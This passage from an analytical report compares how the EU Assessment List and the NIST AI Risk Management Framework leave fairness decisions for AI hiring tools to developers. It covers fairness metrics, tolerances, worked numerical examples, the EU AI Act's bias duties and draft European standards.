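| Average absolute odds difference | The average size of the gaps in true and false positive rates | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |
| Standardized mean difference | Average scores, relative to their spread | (59 − 65) / 15 = −0.4 |

The tool is perfectly fair by two of these measures and favours group A by the other two. The suggested actions include no rule for deciding which result should count. In the framework itself, NIST writes that analysis can show the size of a trade-off between characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as privacy and accuracy, but cannot resolve it. The resolution depends on the values at stake and should be transparent and justifiable. This advice also fits a conflict between two fairness measures.

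A developer can use hypothesis tests to check almost any measure for statistical significance. A common test divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of a gap produced by chance. The result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap of 18 percentage points gives 0.18 / 0.022, or about 8.2. With 50 in each group, selecting 25 from A and 16 from B gives the same gap, but the result is only 0.18 / 0.098, or about 1.8. A small employer could therefore find no significant difference with a tool that treats group B just as badly, so a developer that relied on the test alone would be most likely to overlook harm where it had the least data.

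#### Custom measures

NIST suggests developing the custom measures together with affected communities. An organisation of blind people might tell the developer that selection rates are irrelevant if its members cannot submit the form. Together they could measure how many people complete it. If 18 of 20 sighted volunteers finish but only nine of 20 screen-reader users do, the developer has found a serious problem. NIST also suggests including disability status in bias tests and looking for ways a design might screen out disabled people.

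Custom measures are also risky because a company could keep adjusting one until its product did well. The Playbook offers some protection. In its guidance on MEASURE 2.13, which covers whether the metrics work, NIST warns that organisations can game or oversimplify measurements and suggests reviewing whether users and the affected community find the metrics acceptable.

#### Acceptable differences and remedies

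The Playbook comes closest to setting a pass mark when it suggests that organisations define acceptable levels of difference between groups and decide in advance what to do if a gap exceeds them. For example, a developer and an employer might agree to stop automatic rejections if women's selection rate falls more than five percentage points below men's, and to resume them only after finding the cause. The EU Assessment List has no comparable question about fairness. The Playbook gives no number for the limit, but says to base it on organisational policies, business requirements, regulation, legal frameworks and ethical standards. It doesn't rank these, so it can't resolve a disagreement between a sales department that wants a limit of ten points and an ethics adviser who wants two.

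To reduce a gap, NIST suggests techniques for three stages:

- *Pre-processing* changes the data before training. The developer could give more weight to records of employees who had career breaks and did well.
- *In-processing* changes the training itself, for example by penalising the program for large gaps between groups as well as for wrong predictions.
- *Post-processing* changes the finished tool's results. The separate cut-offs for men and women are an example.

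NIST recommends working closely with impact assessors and other experts when using post-processing. Those experts should include lawyers, given the warning under GOVERN 1.1. The other two techniques can also use demographic information and are not automatically lawful, although they do not have to apply a different rule to each sex once the tool is in use.

The Playbook presents the fairness assessment as a way to manage computational and statistical bias, which is only one of NIST's three categories of bias. For human-cognitive bias, NIST suggests having specialists study how a system presents its output to users. The developer might find that recruiters anchor less on a broad score band than on an exact score. For systemic bias, NIST suggests considering remedies for differences that stem from people's past unfair decisions. An employer that had given parents duller work and then lower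 ratings would have to change both the tool and how it assigns work.

### MEASURE 3.3: appeals

Under MEASURE 3.3, organisations give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results. Appeals matter especially in hiring because they can produce evidence about rejected applicants, whose performance the employer never sees. In the Playbook, NIST suggests analysing the type, rate and results of appeals, and measuring how many people know they can take part and how many do. But the suggestion on appeals mentions only those by end users. The end user of a hiring tool is a recruiter, so a company that followed the wording literally would leave out appeals by applicants. NIST does suggest, under GOVERN 1.5, that organisations let affected individuals contest results and establish ways to opt out.

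A developer also has to interpret appeals carefully, because one group's appeals can succeed more often even when the tool wrongly rejects the same share of qualified applicants from each group. In the original example, that share is a fifth. The tool rejects 500 people from group A, of whom 100 are qualified, and 680 from group B, of whom 40 are qualified. If 50 rejected applicants from each group appealed and were typical of everyone rejected, a recruiter would find about ten qualified applicants from A and three from B, which could make the tool seem to treat A worse. Real appellants are unlikely to be typical, so the comparison is even harder to interpret in practice.

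### MANAGE: treating, accepting or stopping

The developer now knows, say, that the penalty for gaps lowers women's selection rate by eight percentage points. Under MANAGE 1.1, somebody decides whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. It may therefore fix a less serious problem before a more serious one that is expensive to fix.

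For the most important risks, NIST lists four possible responses under MANAGE 1.3. The developer could *mitigate* the risk by removing the penalty. It could *avoid* the risk by not selling the tool for jobs in which many applicants have had career breaks. It could *transfer* the risk, for instance with a contract making the employer pay for any lawsuit, but this would not help the women the tool rejects. It could also *accept* the risk and carry on. NIST does not rule out accepting fairness risks, except where the harm reaches the unacceptable level at which development and deployment should stop.

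Under MANAGE 1.4, a developer that accepts some risk should document the remaining risk to organisations that acquire the system and to end users. The employer and its recruiters would learn about the eight-point gap, but the subcategory does not include applicants. Applicants might hear about the problem under MANAGE 4.3, in which the organisation communicates incidents and errors to affected communities, though a company could argue that a gap it knew about and accepted is neither an incident nor an error.

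Under MANAGE 2.1, the organisation considers the resources it needs and any workable alternatives without AI. Under MANAGE 2.4, it has the means to override or switch off a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and people clearly responsible for doing so. Whether an unfair tool meets that description depends on the purpose the developer recorded under MAP. A tool that reproduces managers' prejudice is working as intended if its purpose is to "predict managers' ratings", but if its purpose is to "identify people who would do the job well, whatever their sex", it is failing and the employer has grounds to switch it off.

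### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A language model that writes summaries of applicants raises problems that the original framework hardly covers. NIST addressed them in its 2024 Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists 12 risks, including "Harmful Bias and Homogenization".

The part on bias covers both what a model depicts and how well it works. NIST cites image generators that show too few women and people from racial minorities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges. It also warns that language models may perform worse in some languages and dialects. People may wrongly assume that a model works equally well for everyone, and a group for which it works badly could then be worse off than with no model.

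*Homogenization* means that outputs become too uniform. One cause is that many products rely on the same underlying model, so a flaw in it can affect them all. NIST calls such models possible bottlenecks. In hiring, the effect on an individual could be severe. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 20% chance of being wrongly rejected by each of ten employers. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%. Each employer's true positive rate is 0.8 in both cases, so its own fairness tests would not reveal the difference.

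The profile expands the Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 2.11. It suggests that developers run public benchmarks such as the Winogender schemas, sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, to test whether a model links occupations with men or women. It also suggests recording the limits of such benchmarks, including the possibility that the questions were in a model's training data. Developers can also run field tests with members of different groups, and try prompts with very little context, such as the single word "leader", to see whom the model depicts. If a model's output feeds into a yes-or-no decision or a number, NIST again suggests demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity where appropriate. An employer that uses a model to write its summaries could therefore apply these measures to the resulting interview decisions.

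NIST also suggests checking how much of a model's training data came from other AI systems. Too much can cause *model collapse*, in which rare kinds of content gradually disappear from a model's output. A model that learned mostly from AI-written résumés might handle unusual careers worse than ordinary ones. As in the Playbook, NIST lets the organisation decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

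### The revision of the framework

NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to eliminate references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), misinformation, and climate change. In December 2026, version 1.0 of the framework was still current, and NIST said a replacement was in progress. The agency plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

Two of the three targets, "misinformation" and "climate change", hardly affect the framework itself because neither term appears in its running text. The third could affect several passages on fairness, depending on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction.

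| Passage in version 1.0 | Relevant wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of GOVERN 3 | Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | Removal or rewriting on any reading |
| Appendix A, on who designs AI | Experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | The same |
| GOVERN 3.1, MAP 1.2 and the section on the framework's audience | Demographically diverse teams | Change only on a broad reading |
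| Section 3.7, on fairness | Concerns for "equality and equity" | Change only on a broad reading |
| Executive summary | "Inequitable" outcomes and "equitable" technology | Change only on a broad reading |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Fairness and bias | None required |

If NIST removed "equity" from section 3.7, the section's description of fairness would refer to equality but not equity. Extra time for a dyslexic applicant would fit that description less easily, although the warning about systems that people with disabilities cannot use could stay. The Playbook might change more, because it contains the suggestions for intersecting groups and affected communities, which NIST could reconsider even though the instruction does not mention them.

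The administration's main reason is that AI should be free of ideology. The Action Plan gives the instruction in a section on free speech and argues that AI bought by the government should reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas". An executive order issued the same day, on "woke AI" in the federal government, describes DEI as a threat to accurate output. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings.

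Critics object that the government is putting its own ideology into a technical document, and that removing this vocabulary will make companies less likely to notice discrimination. The order's example, a picture of a Viking of the wrong race, is a real failure, but it has little to do with most of the passages in the table. The picture is inaccurate, and NIST already treats validity as the base for every other characteristic. GOVERN 3 concerns who takes part in managing risk. In the Playbook, NIST attributes the benefit of a diverse staff to how a team with a collective perspective behaves, not to the "presumed beliefs of individual workers". The administration has a better case against treating a team's demographics as a substitute for testing, since Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. Their finding about shared errors still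 supports having a mixed team.

Removing the words would not repeal any law, so an employer would still be liable for disparate treatment. A developer could still run every test suggested in the current Playbook. Companies that rely on NIST to tell them what to look for would lose the most.

In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST committed to recording every change in a table with its date and a description. A minor revision would be numbered 1.1, while a major one would change the first number. NIST also planned a formal review with input from the AI community by 2028.

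The new version may use different terms for AI. The topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST modified in September 2026, now has that title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NIST also uses the new term in other work prompted by the Action Plan. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, following a workshop with more than 400 participants, on how organisations should handle "super intelligence (SI)" incidents, including harm from malfunctions.

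NIST is also expanding its own testing with an AI Technology Evaluation, unveiled in July 2026, which will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). To find out whether a model works worse for one group of applicants than for another, the developer of a hiring tool would need more than an overall grade. They would need separate results for each group, from a test that resembles the task the model will do.

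## The decisions left to the developer

If a developer picks equalized odds for its hiring tool, that formula alone does not determine whether the tool passes. The developer also has to decide what it means by fairness, which groups to compare, which outcome to count, how large a gap to tolerate, what data to test on, whom to consult and what to do about a bad result. Including the choice of formula, that makes eight decisions. The expert group and NIST offer some guidance on nearly all of them but leave the choices to the developer.

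NIST states in *Framing Risk* (2023) and the later section on trustworthiness that it prescribes no risk tolerance and leaves the "precise threshold values" to human judgment. It does not specify whose judgment. Organisations set their own tolerance under MAP 1.5, so their staff presumably make these judgments, although NIST adds that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy a system.

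The expert group makes no comparable statement about fairness, although its glossary mentions that the right metric for accuracy depends on the task.

### The eight decisions, clause by clause

The quotations below from the Assessment List are all from Requirement 5, as reprinted in *Accountability*. Those from the AI RMF come from its numbered sections and subcategories, except for one from the Playbook.

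| Decision | Assessment List | AI RMF | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of fairness | "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" | Fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity" (section 3.7) | Which idea of fairness to adopt |
| Groups compared | "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" | Fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function" (MEASURE 2.11); "across, within, and intersecting groups" (Playbook) | Which groups to test, and how finely to divide them |
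| Outcome counted | Groups "disproportionately affected by the outcomes of the AI system" | "Construct validation" is among the matters to document (MAP 2.3) | Whether to count interviews, job offers or something else, and who counts as qualified |
| Formula | "A quantitative analysis or metrics" | Human judgment decides on "the specific metrics" (section 3) | Which formula to use |
| Tolerance | No question about the size of a gap | "Does not prescribe risk tolerance" (section 1); the organisation determines and documents its own (MAP 1.5) | The number |
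| Test data | "Diversity and representativeness of end-users and/or subjects in the data" | "Conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" (MEASURE 2.3) | How similar, and how many people |
| People consulted | "Did you consult with the impacted communities about the correct definition of fairness" | Affected communities, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (MEASURE 1.3) | Who speaks for a community, and whether its view changes anything |
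| Response to a bad result | "Did you establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system?" | "Mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" (MANAGE 1.3) | Whether to change the tool, withdraw it or carry on |

These decisions affect one another, so a tolerance that looks strict can turn out to be lax. Suppose the developer allows a gap of five percentage points between groups. In the running example, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A for interview and 320 of 1,000 from group B. The gap is 18 points, so the tool fails. Now suppose the employer offers jobs to one in five of the people it interviews from each group, which is 10% of applicants from group A and 6.4% from group B. If the developer counts job offers instead of interviews, the gap is only 3.6 points and the tool passes, although the applicants' outcomes are the same. The ratio of group B's rate to group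 A's is 0.64 for both interviews and job offers.

When the developer chooses the outcome, they also decide who counts as qualified. Under MAP 2.3, NIST mentions construct validation, which means checking that a measurement captures what it is supposed to. For the hiring tool, the developer would examine whether managers' ratings reflect how well people do the job. This is the closest any subcategory comes to addressing prejudiced ratings. The expert group's questions about data under Requirement 5 mostly concern who is in the data, but a dataset that includes many women can still contain unfair ratings of them.

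MEASURE 2.3 could cause trouble for a developer that tests its tool on the records of past employees. Those people were all hired, so they are not much like the people who will apply. In the Playbook, NIST suggests analysing how the intended population differs from the actual one, and setting thresholds that trigger an alert when a dataset stops being representative. The developer, who again has to choose the threshold, might ask the employer to report back if the share of applicants over 55 is more than twice that in the test data.

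A tolerance also depends on what the developer compares the tool with. NIST writes in *Framing Risk* that managing the risks of a system meant to replace human activity requires some baseline for comparison, which is hard to do systematically because people and AI systems carry out tasks differently. A tool with a ratio of 0.64 is an improvement if the employer's recruiters used to select group B at half the rate of group A, but it makes things worse if their ratio was 0.75. A developer could reasonably base its limit on the recruiters' record, an external figure such as four-fifths, or both.

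### Two firms test the same tool

Suppose two firms independently develop the tool from the running example, and both versions select the same applicants. Each firm tests its version on the same 2,000 applicants, all of whom have completed a work sample, a short piece of the actual job. Both firms have records of who passed. Those who passed are the 500 people in group A and 200 in group B whom the example treats as qualified.

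One firm adopts equalized odds and tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points in either error rate. The other adopts the four-fifths rule. Their answers to the Assessment List's questions about the definition of fairness might look like this:

| Question | Firm using equalized odds | Firm using the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is the definition commonly used and implemented? | Yes. It is common in research, and the team applied it from the first prototype to the final test. | Yes. It has been in US federal guidelines since 1978, and the team applied it at the same stages. |
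| Did the firm consider other definitions? | Yes. It rejected the four-fifths rule because that rule ignores who is qualified. | Yes. It rejected equalized odds because the work sample might itself be biased. |
| Did it consult affected communities? | Yes. The representatives it met wanted equally capable people to have equal chances. | Yes. The representatives it met wanted every group to get a reasonable share of the interviews. |
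| Did it ensure an analysis or metrics? | Yes. The true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, and the false positive rate is 0.2 in both. | Yes. The selection ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. |
| Did it establish mechanisms to ensure fairness? | Yes. It repeats the test every three months and suspends sales if a gap exceeds five points. | Yes. It does not sell a tool with a ratio below 0.8. |
| **Verdict on the tool** | **Satisfactory** | **Unsatisfactory** |

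Each firm honestly answers yes five times. The four-fifths firm's last answer is yes even though its tool failed, because the expert group asks whether the firm has a mechanism, and it has one that just stopped a sale. That firm might still rate itself lower on Requirement 5 in the web tool. Its diagram would then look worse than the other firm's, although the other firm is about to sell the same product.

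Under the AI RMF, the firms' records could read as follows:

| Part of the framework | Firm using equalized odds | Firm using the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (MAP 1.5) | A gap of at most five points in either error rate | A selection ratio of at least 0.8 |
| What the firm will not measure (MEASURE 1.1) | Unequal selection rates, because they may reflect differences in qualifications | Unequal error rates, because the work sample may be biased |
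| Test conditions (MEASURE 2.3) | 2,000 applicants for jobs like those the employer will fill | The same |
| Result (MEASURE 2.11) | No gap in either rate | A ratio of 0.64 |
| Whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1) | Yes | No |
| Response (MANAGE 1.3) | None, since the result is within tolerance | Mitigation: revise the tool and test it again |

Both firms have done what NIST describes. The Playbook's measures include equalized odds but not the selection ratio, though NIST offers them only as examples. The Playbook also suggests documenting whether a system that relates to people unfairly advantages or disadvantages "a particular social group", and how. The firm using equalized odds would write that its system does not, while the firm using the four-fifths rule would write that its system disadvantages group B.

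A diligent firm that chose equalized odds would probably still come across the figure of 0.64. Under GOVERN 1.1 it has to understand the legal requirements for its product, and a firm that sells to US employers would almost certainly learn about the four-fifths rule. If it then listed group B's lower selection rate as a risk, under MANAGE 1.4 it would have to tell the employer about any part of that risk it had not dealt with. But it could still report the tool as satisfactory.

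The four-fifths firm is not simply stricter. Suppose its revised tool makes the same selections in group A but selects 400 people from group B, 100 qualified and 300 unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B, old version | Group B, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 | 320 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 | 100 |
| Selection ratio | | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
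| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 |

The ratio has reached 0.8, so the four-fifths firm now reports the tool as satisfactory. The equalized-odds firm would reject it, because the true positive rates are 30 points apart. Group B gets 80 more interviews than before, but 60 fewer of its qualified members get one. The four-fifths firm could reply that it never trusted the work sample, and that some of the 300 people who failed it may be capable. If so, the table overstates the damage. To settle this, the firms would need evidence beyond their test results about whether the work sample is fair.

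### What a careless firm would have to admit

The two firms disagree about fairness, but both considered it carefully. Another firm might use the first fairness measure its software offers, consult nobody, keep no notes and publish an application form that does not work with a screen reader. If this firm applied either the Assessment List or the AI RMF honestly, it would have to admit some of these failings.

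*No consultation.* The firm would have to answer no to the expert group's question about consulting communities on the definition of fairness. It could cite its own risk tolerance as an excuse under MEASURE 1.3, but MEASURE 4.1 has no such exception. Under MEASURE 4.1, consultation "with domain experts and other end users" informs how the organisation measures risk, so a firm that has consulted nobody falls short. The firm could meet MEASURE 4.1 without consulting applicants, however, by talking to an occupational psychologist and a few recruiters, because applicants are not end users of the tool. MEASURE 4.3 does include affected communities, but it concerns whether the system's performance has improved or declined, and by then the firm has already decided what to measure.

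The firm might be able to answer the expert group's question about other definitions from memory, if someone recalls that demographic parity came up in a meeting. It would have more difficulty with Requirement 7, where the expert group asks whether the organisation has made the system auditable, for example by keeping the development process traceable and logging the system's outcomes, and whether independent third parties can audit it. A firm without notes cannot say yes to the part about traceability. But a firm could log every version of its tool and still not record why it chose its fairness measure.

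This failing is easier to see under the AI RMF. The firm has not documented its tolerance (MAP 1.5) or its metrics (MEASURE 2.1), and it could not answer a question that the NIST Playbook suggests documenting: "What is the justification for the metrics selected?"

Neither document provides a reliable way to detect a firm that writes its reasons after seeing its test results. Suppose a test shows a gap of 12 points between men and women, and the firm then records a tolerance of 15. NIST lets organisations return to MAP after MEASURE, and no subcategory calls for the firm to set its tolerance before it sees the results. The expert group's question about other definitions contains the word "before", but it applies to the definition, not the acceptable gap. An employer could guard against a tolerance set after the fact by asking for dated records of the tolerance and the first test.

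*An inaccessible form.* The Assessment List is clearly better at catching this fault. The firm would have to answer no when asked whether its interface works with screen readers, and probably also when asked whether it had assessed the interface's usability for people with disabilities. NIST covers the problem in section 3.7 and the Playbook, but none of the 72 subcategories mentions whether people with disabilities can use the system. In the Core, the word "accessibility" appears only in the heading of GOVERN 3, which is about the workforce. A firm that worked through the subcategories alone could therefore miss the fault unless it had identified blind applicants as an affected group under MAP. The feedback process under MEASURE 3.3 might reveal it later, if blind applicants could use the complaints form.

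### Rival definitions and unused metrics

The expert group asks about other definitions of fairness, while NIST suggests recording the metrics that the organisation considered but did not use. These are different tasks, because a definition is an idea of what people are owed and a metric is a way of calculating something. A firm could list the selection ratio, the difference in selection rates and a significance test for that difference as three metrics it had considered. All three express the idea that groups should be selected at similar rates, so the firm would not have considered any other definition. A team could also consider another definition without calculating anything, for example by discussing whether parents with career breaks deserve some allowance.

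The expert group's question is better at prompting debate about what fairness means, and only the expert group specifically directs organisations to consult the people affected about it. Communities that help develop NIST's custom metrics can influence what the developer measures, but the developer may already have chosen a definition of fairness before involving them. However, an organisation that has consulted a community about definitions still needs formulas, and only the Playbook names any.

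NIST also goes further than the expert group by asking organisations to check whether their chosen metrics work. It explains in *Framing Risk* that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses of AI, so any first choice of metric is provisional. The firm using the four-fifths rule would benefit from the review under MEASURE 2.13. A reviewer who compared its selections with the work sample would see that the ratio had improved while more of the group's qualified applicants were being rejected, and might recommend reporting both figures.

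For this review, NIST suggests, among other things, considering descriptive approaches in place of overly complex methods. The reviewer might, for instance, read thirty rejected applications from group B and describe what was wrong with the decisions. Requirement 5 of the Assessment List has no question about whether the metric is any good. The expert group asks about monitoring for bias throughout the system's life, but a firm that monitors with a poor metric will keep missing the same problem.

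### Deciding not to measure

Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST lets an organisation leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the decision, and the Playbook suggests adding a justification. There are good reasons to allow this. Suppose only six of the 2,000 test applicants are deaf, and the tool selects three of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 12% to 88%, so the result is compatible with anything from severe discrimination to a large advantage. Reporting "50%, no gap" would mislead the employer, and it would be more honest to say that the test included too few deaf applicants to tell whether there is a gap.

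NIST cautions in *Framing Risk* that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. The developer should therefore not assume the tool is safe for deaf applicants just because it has no figure for them. In MEASURE 3.2, NIST suggests considering ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet. The developer could invite deaf volunteers to try the tool, or count complaints.

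The expert group's question about metrics does not offer this option. A firm with no usable measure for deaf applicants can answer no, which tells a reader very little, or yes, because it has measured something else. NIST's approach produces a more useful record but is also easier to abuse. A firm that suspects its tool treats older applicants badly could write that it "will not" measure age and give cost as the reason. NIST does not list acceptable reasons. A reader would at least see that the firm had left out age. The same firm could complete Requirement 5 without mentioning age, provided it had tested some other group.

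### Existing comparisons

Published comparisons of the two documents are mostly much less detailed than this. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 AI risk assessment frameworks, which they had collected in November 2022 from governments, companies and other organisations. NIST had not yet published version 1.0 of the AI RMF, so they used a draft last updated in August 2022. Because the frameworks used different vocabularies, they matched each one to the eight principles in Australia's AI ethics guidelines, one of which is fairness.

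The AI RMF and the Assessment List look very similar in Xia and colleagues' table. Both cover all eight principles and every stage of a system's life, and both apply to any region and sector. They are also among only five of the 16 frameworks that arrange their questions or checklists by principle. They differ mainly in the type of assessment, which Xia and colleagues class as "procedural" for the Assessment List and "descriptive" for the AI RMF. These labels fit the Assessment List's questions and the AI RMF's outcomes reasonably well. For fairness measures, however, the AI RMF gives more detailed instructions than the Assessment List once the Playbook is included, although the labels could suggest the opposite.

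Comparing the documents by principle shows only that both cover fairness. It leaves out that the expert group asks about rival definitions and that NIST has organisations review their metrics. Using a common set of principles also hides a difference in what fairness means. Australia's guidelines treat contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, as a separate principle, so a comparison based on them lists both documents as covering it under the same heading, even though only the expert group counts redress as part of fairness.

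Short summaries can mislead too. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a page in an online guide to software quality, says the framework's fairness characteristic means that systems are "free from unjustified bias and discrimination", a condition NIST does not set. A firm that relied on this summary would hold its tool to a stricter standard than NIST's, and no single fairness measure could show that the tool had met it.

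Crosswalks, which match the parts of one document to those of another, would be more useful to a firm that works with both documents. The crosswalks that arc42 mentions connect the AI RMF with the OECD's AI principles, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, but not with the Assessment List.

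## Laws and standards that narrow the choice

Some laws deal with decisions that the Assessment List and the AI RMF leave open. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to reach a particular score on a particular fairness measure. New York City comes closest, because it prescribes a formula for hiring tools and requires employers to publish the results.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Fairness measure | Tolerance |
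|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on bias in data | Apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | None named | None |
| Draft European standard on managing bias | Not yet adopted | None named in its published scope | None in its published scope |
| Colorado's AI act of 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | None named | None |
| Texas's AI act | In force since 1 January 2026 | None named | None |
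| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Impact ratio | None |

### Bias in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties fall on the developers ("providers" in the Act) of high-risk systems, such as tools for filtering job applications.

The expert group's principles appear in recital 27, in the Act's preamble. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, quote the recital's description of fairness, which includes promoting "equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity" and avoiding discriminatory impacts and unfair biases. A recital can help a court interpret a law but creates no duties, so a developer does not break the Act merely by not using the Assessment List. Barr and colleagues also point out that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, so including the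 group's principle in the recital does not make it more exact.

Article 10 contains the binding duties, which cover the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and then to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. This is stricter than MEASURE 2.11 in the AI RMF, which a developer can meet by documenting a gap without fixing it. But developers still have to work out which measures are appropriate and how much bias may remain.

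Article 10 also requires the data practices of the hiring tool's developer to cover its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so the developer would have to consider whether managers' ratings measure good work. It must also pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as happens when the ratings of people the tool selected become its next training data.

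The datasets must also be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. "Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so a developer with records of only a dozen employees with foreign degrees has to judge for itself whether that is enough.

Barr and colleagues note that the developer's technical documentation and instructions for use must cover how the system performs for specific groups. An employer should therefore learn something about how the tool treats women before using it. But the Act does not specify which figures count as performance, so the firm that chose equalized odds could report equal error rates and leave out the selection ratio of 0.64.

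In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is best understood as product-safety law, which regulates bias as a technical fault and leaves the legal question of discrimination to the existing equality directives. A developer could therefore comply with Article 10 and still sell a tool that puts an employer in breach of equality law, for example because the employer cannot justify the tool's penalty for career breaks. Deman also finds a gap in the Act's treatment of emergent bias, which appears only once a system is in use. For example, a tool tested on applicants for office jobs might show bias only when an employer uses it for warehouse jobs.

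### The new timetable

The duties in Article 10 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Hiring tools and other systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of how they are used now have until 2 December 2027. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028.

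The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that technical standards and national supervision were both late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay is longer for some tools than the new date suggests, because a system already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A developer could start selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, leave the design alone, and never have to examine its data under Article 10. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the developer has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

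The equality directives apply regardless of this timetable, so an employer that discriminates with a hiring tool in December 2026 is already breaking the law.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Comparing ethnic groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. This ban does not cover sex or age, so a developer can more easily test for differences between the sexes or age groups.

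The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems that needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

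- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
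- It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Read strictly, these conditions bar an employer that buys a tool from giving the developer its records of applicants' ethnicity. The employer could instead run the test itself and send the developer only the totals for each group, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can recognise an individual. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat a test a year later, because the organisation may have to collect it again.

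Article 4a has applied since the Omnibus entered into force. The legislators wanted to give developers time to prepare for Article 10, so they made the permission to use sensitive data apply well before the duty to look for bias. Developers not covered by Article 10 have the permission without the duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) makes the same point about the extension. A developer can no longer cite the GDPR as a complete bar to testing for ethnic bias, but the AI Act does not require it to run the test before December 2027.

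### The draft European standard

The details that Article 10 leaves out could come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for the public bodies that promote equal treatment, explains why developers would use one. Following the standard is voluntary, but gives them a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they comply with the requirements it covers. The standard could therefore influence developers much more than the Assessment List ever did.

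JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standard on bias, prEN 18283. It covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. According to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), this includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, describes the subject as bias that the provider or deployer does not intend.

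Neither description names a fairness measure or a tolerance. The published scope also gives the developer's specification a large role. If the developer specifies that the tool should prefer applicants without career breaks, the resulting gap between men and women is arguably something the developer wanted. The standard could not make that gap lawful, since Article 10 covers any bias likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not the developer specified it. But a team that worked only from its own specification could overlook the problem.

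The word "measures" in the title suggests that the finished standard will describe some formulas, though it could also mean actions. CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias that the European bodies have already adopted, has separate entries for equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, which compares false positive rates. A similar list in the new standard would give developers a shared vocabulary, but they would still have to choose among the formulas.

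A fixed tolerance seems even less likely. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the companion draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". This requirement is close to MAP 1.5 in the AI RMF, except that a developer relying on the standard could not skip it.

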